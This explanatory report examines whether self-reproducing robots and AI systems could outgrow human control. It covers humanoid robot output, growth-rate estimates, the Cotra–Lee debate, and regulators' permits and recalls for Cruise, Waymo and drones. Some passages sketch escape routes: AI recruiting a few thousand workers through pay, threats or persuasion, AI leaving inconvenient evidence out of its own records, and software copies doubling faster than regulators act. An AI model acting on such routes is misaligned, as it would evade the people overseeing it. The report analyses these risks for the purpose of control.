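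Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, matter more for self-reproduction because they could in principle take over jobs designed for human bodies. Their numbers are small, and counts vary, probably because the counters define "humanoid" differently. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, five times as many as a year earlier, with 78% from China, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese industry report that put China's shipments above 40,000.

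The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, had built 20,000 robots by September 2026. More than 300 of them entertain and guide visitors at a theme park in southern China, and another 100 work as shopping guides in the British supermarket chain Asda. AgiBot's robots also test tablet computers in a factory in Nanchang, but that model has wheels.

### What people still do in a robot factory

The German company Agile Robots now uses robots to build other robots, as Koetsier describes in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026). Fanuc does the same. Robots in such plants do the machining, lifting and repetitive assembly, while people bring the parts, handle soft or tangled items, and step in when something goes wrong.

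Robots have trouble handling soft materials. In 2018 Tesla abandoned a robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs because it could not pick up the mats reliably. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that the company had automated too much and said that human hands were far better than robots at picking up fluff.

Humanoid robots have so far taken over only a few narrow factory jobs. In 2025, robots made by the Californian company Figure spent about eleven months at BMW's plant in South Carolina on one task, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure found that the robots' forearms failed more often than any other part. Loupia (2026), in *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, reports that several economists and roboticists doubt the promised efficiency gains at BMW, Hyundai and Tesla. People are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking,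 Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Shipment figures don't measure how long the robots keep working. AgiBot told a Chinese newspaper that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)).

### The parts that are hard to make

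A robot moves each joint with an actuator, which usually combines an electric motor, a gear, bearings and a position sensor. Tesla's 2022 humanoid prototype had 28 actuators, not counting those in its hands. Each actuator contains parts that few companies make well.

The gear has to convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one without any play. Many robots use a strain wave gear, in which a thin steel cup bends slightly with every turn and must survive millions of turns without cracking. Two Japanese firms, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, made most of the world's precision robot gears for many years, but Chinese rivals have since taken part of the market.

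The strongest motors need magnets made from rare earth elements, and China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of them, and Musk said the resulting delay was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. This was a small example of an outside part delaying robot production. However, engineers can build motors with weaker magnets or none, though these motors are somewhat heavier and less efficient, so a magnet shortage would probably slow a robot industry without stopping it.

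In 1943 American bombers twice attacked Schweinfurt, the town that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, hoping to cripple the whole arms industry. German firms drew on stocks, bought from Sweden, moved production elsewhere and redesigned machines to use fewer bearings. After the war, an American survey of the bombing found no measurable effect on essential war production. Stockpiles and substitutes weaken the ceiling in the earlier model of machine numbers, and in Germany they did so within months.

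The hand is the most difficult part of a humanoid robot to build because it must fit many small actuators, sensors and cables into very little space and survive constant knocks. But a machine economy might do without good hands by redesigning its tools for cruder grippers. Chips are a better part for people to withhold because they have no such substitute.

### Robots that assemble copies of themselves

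Some laboratory robots can already copy themselves in a limited sense. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four identical 10-centimetre cubes. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. The robot bent over, picked up cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them, and the growing copy helped by changing its own position. The robot completed an identical copy in about two and a half minutes.

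The experiment shows that self-assembly does not need much complexity, but each cube came with its motor, processor and magnets already inside, and the table supplied the power. The robot makes none of its own parts, so its closure by that measure is zero. Like von Neumann's machine in a reservoir of parts, it builds copies of itself from ready-made components, which in this case people supplied.

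RepRap is a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started developing in 2005. It prints about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and put the printer together.

Modular robots can also repair themselves in a simple way. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University, again including Lipson, demonstrated robots made of magnetic bars. The robots could add more bars to themselves and discard faulty ones. They replace broken bars rather than mend them, so a population of such robots would still need a supply of new bars. On the closure scale, all these machines are much closer to Fanuc's plant than to the American economy.

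### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a milestone called *self-sufficient AI*. It means AI systems that have the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

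Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If robots could run power stations but people had kept those jobs, the AIs might not survive without them. That leaves room for control through deployment decisions. Cotra doubts this control would last, because she expects AI companies, chipmakers and equipment makers to race to automate. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years.

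In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming to explain how machines can do most of the work and still depend on people. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but there would be no harvest at all without people. She uses the term *adequacy* for the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves. Reaching that point could pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could only just run it.

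### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. His median is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. The two set out their reasons in an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

Lee argues that human hands combine dense touch sensing with precise control of force, and that no robot hand comes close. Cotra suspects that robots' bodies are already better than the software controlling them. Remote control can test this. If a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job and it needs a better controller. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and have since built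 underwater structures and performed surgery. Amputees also farm and weld with simple two-pronged hooks. This evidence supports Cotra's view for many heavy industrial jobs, though people chose those jobs for remote operation partly because they could be done slowly.

Repair is a better argument for Lee. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself, while a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out every week may not be worth running. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, or about $5,000 a week. The robot would pay for itself within two months if each weekly breakdown cost $1,000 in parts and lost time, but would never do so if each cost $5,000. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would reach that limit at $2,500. Frequent breakdowns are therefore tolerable if repair is cheap, but nobody has published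 the repair costs needed to tell whether it is.

Lee also argues that much industrial knowledge has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. TSMC's slow start in Arizona is some evidence for this, since even a company with the right experts took years to reproduce its own methods. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AI could rediscover the rest by experiment. The outcome may depend on whether factories are automated while experienced workers are still there to learn from.

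Lee and Cotra roughly agree on what would change their minds. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. By that test, the 2026 figures favor Cotra. If the second half of the year matches IDC's count for the first, makers will ship about 50,000 humanoids. IDC forecasts more than 750,000 in 2030, which means shipments would nearly double every year. If production kept doubling after that, makers would have built 100 million humanoids in total by 2036. But Lee was thinking of cheap, reliable robots that could take over more and more jobs, and robots that dance for tourists are weak evidence of that.

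Cotra also allows for a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop. There is no production trend from which to forecast their arrival.

### When a few people are enough

AI could escape most human control before it became self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee to imagine AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so that it needed their physical labor but not their expertise. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He expected the arrangement to require tens of millions of people, since somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there breaks. Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough if there were also millions of robots. She guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people,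 but stresses that nobody has mapped the work in enough detail to know.

The number of workers AI needs determines how widely people would have to refuse to cooperate. If it needed 10 million, about one person in 800 would have to cooperate. If it needed 1,000, one in 8 million would be enough, and an AI could probably recruit that many through pay, threats or persuasion. A general strike would then no longer work, though a government might find it easier to locate and stop a thousand workers at a few critical sites than 10 million all over the world.

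Workers who follow step-by-step instructions through an earpiece are also easier to replace than today's chip engineers, who take years of experience out of the factory if they refuse to work. Camera footage of the workers' shifts could become training data for robots that replace both groups, which would weaken Lee's argument about unwritten knowledge.

### Three stages of industrial growth

AI-directed labour is also the first of three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They estimate that AI could roughly double the output of individual manual workers by bringing them closer to the level of the best workers, and triple the output of firms through better organisation. Total output might double again if former office workers took manual jobs. Together, these gains would increase output about tenfold.

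In the next stage, robots would replace the human workers. No single robot would have to copy itself, because a network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that operate those machines. In the last stage, much smaller machines would take over, since small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks, to suggest how quickly the machines might eventually double in number. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated objects to reproduce fast, but it gives little idea of when engineers could build machines that do so.

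Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how long robot factories would take to double, both assuming present-day physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion in value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

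The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could earn back the cost of building it. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the usual productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would be enormously expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the paid mental work involved in building a robot.

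Both estimates rest on adjustments that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The work is a self-described rough research note. Its main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's robot population last took six years to double.

### The input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since replaced these rough ratios with data on the whole economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, what equipment it needs, and how fast that equipment wears out.

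With only one industry, the calculation would be short. Let *a* be the materials used up per dollar of output, *w* the cost of replacing worn-out equipment per dollar of output, and *k* the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If there are no wages and nobody consumes anything, everything left over can go into new equipment, and the yearly growth rate is

g = (1 − a − w)/k

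With a = 0.5, w = 0.1 and k = 0.8, g is 0.5, and output doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. The three numbers become tables *A*, *D* and *K*, and the task is to find a mix of industries, *v*, in which all of them can grow at the same rate:

(I − A − D)v = gKv

Here *I* stands for each industry's own output. The solution gives the fastest growth that the economy can sustain. John von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing machine, also worked out this theory of a self-reproducing economy.

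Binder then adds the costs of automation, mining, construction and consumption. "Emergency hours" are the longer hours that American plants say they could keep up in a national emergency.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operating hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Cost of robots and computing, current hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
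| Cost of robots and computing, emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with part of output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

If factories ran nonstop, the economy would double in nine months, before accounting for consumption. The price of robots makes little difference. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in just over two years at current operating hours. These estimates depend almost entirely on the assumption that machines can do all the work.

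Yearly doubling would not begin immediately, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that machinery production could double within months, but energy production would take four to five years to double and a little over two more to double again. There would be about 20 million robots by the fourth year. These times are counted from the arrival of full automation, which Binder does not date. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly commented that his work shows that such growth is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

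### Objections to yearly doubling

A reader of Binder's first article asked whether anyone could double the production of advanced chips every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow construction by investing more. He also conceded that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This matters because the tables measure inputs in dollars, and a cheap part can be indispensable. A share of spending is misleading for the same reason as a closure percentage. Tables of industries also don't show, for example, how fast robots could learn to make EUV lithography machines.

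Energy is another possible limit. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of buildings and equipment would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that solar panels take time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If that takes a year, a system running only on its own panels could not double in less than about eight months, even if it used all its power to make more panels. This would allow yearly doubling but not doubling every few weeks, unless panels took much less energy to make.

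Other readers asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubles every year, since it would soon make more cars than anyone could drive. Binder's answer is competition between countries. If one country reinvested everything and an equal rival reinvested only half, the first would have twice the rival's production within two years. An arms race could absorb almost any amount of output. Without one, people might choose slower growth, which is a form of manufacture control.

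Binder also considers that machines may never learn to do some jobs. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. The last 5% of the work therefore hardly matters for growth, but it matters a great deal for control, because the people doing it could still halt the other 95%.

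## Permits, recalls and bans for driverless cars, drones and other machines

Governments usually rely on permits to control machines, and can withdraw a permit if a machine proves dangerous. Driverless taxis are the clearest example, because thousands of them make their own driving decisions on public roads and regulators have restricted them several times.

### Cruise's lost permits

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, that its software could cause a car to do this after a collision with someone low on the ground in front of it.

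California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only from another agency. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, with immediate effect. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV found that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It set no end date for the suspension, but let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver.

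The DMV's order covered only California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) records. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It sent new software over the air to its supervised test cars. Shepardson of Reuters reported that the driverless cars would get the fix before returning to service.

Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because it could not earn money from driverless rides in its home city without the permits. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports (Insurance Journal, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*, 2024), and Cruise paid another $500,000 to settle a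 criminal charge over a false report.

The suspension was easy to enforce because Cruise owned the cars and knew where they were. Nobody had to search for them or persuade hundreds of owners to cooperate. The weak point was the evidence, because the DMV depended on Cruise's own cameras to learn what the car had done, even though the crash happened on a public street.

### Waymo's permits and recalls

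American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal office approves a driverless taxi service before it opens. In California, however, the DMV's deployment rules require a manufacturer to have an approved permit before it puts driverless cars on public roads for anything except testing.

California tightened its permit conditions for driverless vehicles in April 2026. A maker must now test with a safety driver, then without one, and cover 50,000 miles at each stage (500,000 for heavy vehicles). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its cars drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*,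 2026).

According to a California State Assembly analysis, thirty-six companies had permits to test self-driving cars with a driver and six had permits to test them without one. Only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a permit for driverless service.

On 21 November 2025, the California DMV extended the area where Waymo may operate to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Less than a year later, the DMV closed the freeways to Waymo.

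In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

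The update did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely before the DMV's decision became public (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

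On 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that its corrections worked, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, although it had no finished repair. The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

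Waymo carries out a recall of this kind by changing the software, or the conditions under which the cars may drive, across the whole fleet, without bringing the cars back to a workshop. After an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company restricted every affected car the same day, using weather controls and map changes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo owns all 3,791 vehicles, so it had no outside owners or dealers to notify. The formal recall came more than two weeks later, when Waymo was still developing a permanent repair.

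Waymo's attempts to correct the cars' behaviour have been much less reliable than its restrictions on where they drive. Besides the construction zones, its cars have had trouble with school buses, sometimes stopping for a bus with flashing red lights and then driving on before the lights went off. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but Austin schools reported five more violations that month after Waymo said it had made the changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

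This supports the central argument for deployment control. The DMV could take the cars off freeways without knowing why they drove into construction zones. Even Waymo's engineers, who know the software best, had already tried and failed to fix the fault.

Restrictions can also put people at risk. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. If its figures hold on freeways, some passengers may now be less safe because they are travelling with human drivers instead. The DMV limited this risk by banning only freeway driving. Waymo's fleet grew by about 18% between the flood recall in May and the November recall, since none of these measures limited its size.

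In California, local emergency officials have the quickest power over driverless cars. They can electronically close an area, for example around a fire. The closure relies on companies, which must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Traffic enforcement also relies on the company to respond, but it is slower. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

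### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is using a similar approach for medical software. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

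If a system completes n cases in such a stage without a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/n. This is because a system that fails with probability p each time has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n cases without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The same approximation works for miles driven.

| Record without a single failure | Highest failure rate it leaves plausible |
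|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3 in 100 |
| 500 patients | 6 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 miles | 1 per 17,000 miles |
| 61.5 million miles | 1 per 20 million miles |

These limits are much too loose for driving, though they may be acceptable for acne creams, where a wrong choice seldom does lasting harm. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, and somebody dies about once every 80 million. California's 50,000 test miles are enough to reveal a car that crashes constantly, but not to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even the 61.5 million miles that Waymo has driven since 2023, according to the State Assembly analysis, would be too few to show that a car causes deaths as rarely as a human driver does.

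Permits must therefore let people learn from machines already in service, and regulators need the power to restrict those machines when a rare fault appears. The calculation also holds only if the system stays the same. After a large software update, the earlier record is weaker evidence, and a system that keeps learning may never build a long record in one fixed form.

### Machines that change after sale

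The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the EU corrected the date soon after publication. The regulation covers factory robots, warehouse vehicles and many other machines, but not aircraft, weapons or cars approved under vehicle law.

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own design and declares that it meets the rules. But an independent testing body must assess a safety function before it is sold if the function uses machine learning and its behaviour can change by itself, which the regulation calls "self-evolving". An example is a system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm before it hits them.

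The manufacturer must consider the dangers that the machine poses on the day of sale and also those that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour develops. It must design the control system so that:

- the machine stays within its defined task and area of movement, even as it learns;
- the system can record data about safety decisions made by software, and keep them for a year;
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

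A mobile machine that works autonomously also needs a way for a supervisor to receive information from it and stop it remotely.

The regulation has separate rules for changes that the manufacturer did not plan. If a factory owner installs new software on a robot, and the software creates a danger that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, the owner has made a "substantial modification". Anyone who does this takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the changed machine assessed again. The rule works well when a person or company makes the change. If a robot rewrote its own safety software in a way that nobody had foreseen, it would be much less clear who had modified it. The original manufacturer would probably be blamed for failing to keep the robot within its limits, but by then the robot might already be in thousands of factories.

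National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct a dangerous product, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Machines sold under the old directive can stay in use, so the new design rules will cover all of Europe's machines only once owners have replaced the old ones.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, think existing robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because safety tests assume fairly stable behaviour. They also find that the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act overlap in confusing ways. The first problem is more serious for control, because lawmakers can fix overlapping requirements, but a test before sale is weak evidence about a machine that may behave differently a year later. The EU's requirement that people can always correct the machine is a sensible response, provided the people responsible notice when it needs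 correcting.

### Making drones visible

Small drones are harder to supervise than driverless taxis because they have so many owners. The United States has more than 800,000 registered drones, and no company controls them all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires most of them to broadcast their identity and location through a system called Remote ID.

A drone with Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to transmit an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of its control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. Police can then ask the FAA who registered the drone. A new drone with built-in Remote ID tests the equipment before take-off and will not take off if the test fails.

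The FAA published the rule in January 2021, and pilots had to comply from 16 September 2023. Because add-on transmitters were scarce, the FAA delayed full enforcement until 16 March 2024. Owners of older drones could attach a transmitter or fly within sight in approved areas. The government brought existing machines under a new rule without confiscating them, though it took more than three years.

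Remote ID shows where a drone is but does not stop it, whereas some makers have used software to block flights in restricted areas. It also depends on the owner's cooperation, because someone who builds a drone from parts can leave the transmitter out. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no quick way to give them the registration details they need to identify a drone's owner.

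Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight face rules more like those for driverless taxis. Since 2016 the FAA's rules for small commercial drones have required the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in view unless the operator has a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flights out of view. Small operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate and closer supervision. A delivery company with a permit could have no more than 100 active drones.

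The proposal puts responsibility on the company instead of on a pilot for each aircraft, which makes sense if one person is to supervise many drones. The cap on fleet size is unusual among these controls because it limits how many machines a company can operate as well as where they go. In the earlier model of machine numbers, the cap would keep the legal stock at or below 100 per permitted company however cheap drones became, but only while the FAA could tell which company operated each drone.

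### Restrictions on foreign-made drones and robots

The United States has also restricted machines because of where they come from. Most American drone users fly aircraft made by DJI, a Chinese company. In December 2024 Congress gave national-security agencies a year to assess whether drones from DJI and its Chinese rival Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency completed the assessment, the companies would automatically go on the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment.

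On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some military-approved drones and products with enough American content until 1 January 2027.

Officials based this decision on a security assessment, mainly of what foreign makers or governments might do. They worried about spying, foreign interference and dependence on foreign suppliers. Unlike the DMV in the Cruise case, they did not have to show that each banned model had caused harm. This lets a government act before an accident, but it makes mistakes harder to detect, because banning a harmless drone produces no obvious evidence that the drone was harmless.

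Under the ban, owners could keep flying the foreign drones they had, and shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. The government thus chose a slow method, since the number of foreign drones falls only after sales of the old models dwindle and existing drones wear out.

An owner can act much faster. In January 2020 the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones over security concerns about Chinese technology, with exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires. It needed only one order because it employed the drones' pilots.

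Restrictions on components can also hurt the country that imposes them. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supply. For several months Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone. American firms could assemble drones, but they still depended on batteries from China, the country whose drones Washington wanted to replace.

American restrictions on other foreign robots are newer. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. The investigation can lead to tariffs or import limits. The department had already issued a rule in January 2025 that bans the sale of connected vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian software, including software for automated driving, from the 2027 model year. The ban on related hardware starts three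 model years later, which gives carmakers time to find other suppliers. Cars from earlier model years can stay on the road.

### Ukraine's dispersed drone production

Licensing may achieve little when a government wants as many machines as possible, as wartime Ukraine shows. By official counts, the country had seven drone makers before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and about 500 by 2025. Production rose from a few thousand drones in 2022 to about 2.2 million in 2024.

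Most were small "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers using a camera on the aircraft. The pilot often crashes the drone into a target with an explosive on board. Each drone costs a few hundred dollars, and a worker can assemble one on an ordinary table from a frame, motors, a flight controller, a camera and a radio. Volunteers have built them at home after taking free online courses, then sent them away for testing before soldiers used them.

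The Ukrainian government encouraged this growth in 2023 by removing import taxes on drones and their parts, simplifying military purchasing and letting makers earn profits of up to 25% on state contracts. A strict permit system like California's would have delayed weapons that soldiers needed immediately. Money was often the main limit on legal production, because makers could build more drones than the state could afford.

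Russia had strong reasons to stop this production, and it had missiles. It hit some factories, but output still rose because the work was spread over so many sites. If a hostile army cannot shut down hundreds of workshops, inspectors would also have trouble doing so without help from the people who work there.

In principle, these drones should be easy to control through manufacture, but nobody who could stop production wants to. Suppose Ukraine builds 4 million a year and each lasts a month on average. The earlier formula gives a stock of only about 333,000, which would halve in three weeks if production stopped. The stock of ordinary machines in the first example took three and a half years to halve.

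Imported parts are another possible point of control, since many drone motors, magnets and electronics come from China. China tightened its export rules for drone parts in 2023 and 2024. As with German ball bearings, the pressure encouraged substitutes. Ukrainian drone makers bought through intermediaries and began making more parts themselves. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components, although the chips inside those components are probably foreign.

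For most of the war, Ukraine effectively prevented private makers from exporting their drones, and many complained about the lost sales. Companies that relied on army contracts had good reason to obey. The Ukrainian case shows that governments can keep some control over small makers, but have little reason to restrict production when they fear an enemy more than the machines.

### What would fail for autonomous systems

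California regulates Waymo under unusually good conditions. The DMV deals with one company, which drives its cars in public and needs the DMV's permit to do business. The fleet grows only when the company adds cars. With autonomous systems that could reproduce, regulators might lose each of these advantages, though probably not all at the same time.

A regulator needs to know whom to restrict. With software copying, the number of possible operators can grow very quickly, because anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. American regulators also have no operating permit to suspend for most AI models, and rely largely on voluntary commitments by AI companies. With physical reproduction, the number of operators should grow more slowly, because the first robot-run factories will probably belong to a few large companies, which governments can identify as easily as they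 identify Waymo.

An AI system in a data centre would also be harder to observe than a driverless car. A passing driver can film a taxi that enters a construction zone, but the AI system looks much like any other customer's software. Large mines and factories are hard to hide, but regulators may still depend on the system or its owner for an account of what went wrong. Cruise's crash happened in the middle of San Francisco, yet the DMV did not learn at first that the car had dragged someone. An AI that controlled its own records could also leave out inconvenient evidence, and there might be no other copy.

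Fines and lost permits influence companies because companies have money and want to stay in business. A program without an owner would have no licence to lose, but the computer it ran on would still belong to somebody, and a government could hold that owner liable for failing to shut the program down. This might work well against large cloud companies but badly against millions of people whose home computers had been hijacked. Governments could also seize the land, factories and power connections used by physical machines, even if they found nobody to fine.

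Software copying differs from physical reproduction most in its speed. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. If a program doubled its numbers every day and found enough computers, one copy would become about 4 million in that time. In the six days between the Burlingame incident and the freeway ban, it would become 64. Regulators issuing and withdrawing permits at this pace cannot contain such a program once it has escaped, so they would have to control it before release or through the computers it runs on.

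An industrial economy that doubled every year would grow by only about 4% in 22 days. Regulators as slow as today's could keep up with that if they could still identify the factories and enforce an order to stop. They would be less certain to give the order. Ukraine restricted its drone makers very little because it needed their drones to survive, and a government that feared falling behind a rival's robot factories would have a similar reason to keep its own running.

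## Control after sale through repairs, updates and remote disabling

Waymo could restrict its cars within a day because it still owned them. Most makers sell their machines, but buyers continue to need parts, software and services from the maker. Maintenance control depends on this need and, unlike a production ban, can affect machines that already exist.

### What a machine loses when support stops

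The oldest method is to withhold spare parts. Newer methods work through software. A maker *signs* its software by attaching a code that only its secret key can produce, and the machine's controller rejects software without a valid code. Makers also control diagnostic tools, which are programs that read a machine's faults. On some machines, a new part will not work until one of these programs registers it. Many machines use cloud services, where computers in a data centre do part of their work. *Remote disabling* uses software controlled by the maker or owner to stop a machine from a distance.

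| What the maker does | What the machine loses | How long it keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds spare parts | Replacements for worn parts | Until an essential part fails and the owner cannot buy, salvage or copy another |
| Stops signed updates | Fixes for faults and security holes | Often for years, though intruders find it easier to attack |
| Withholds diagnostic tools | Repairs that require the tool | Until it first needs such a repair |
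| Closes cloud services | Whatever the data centre did for it | Until the servers stop |
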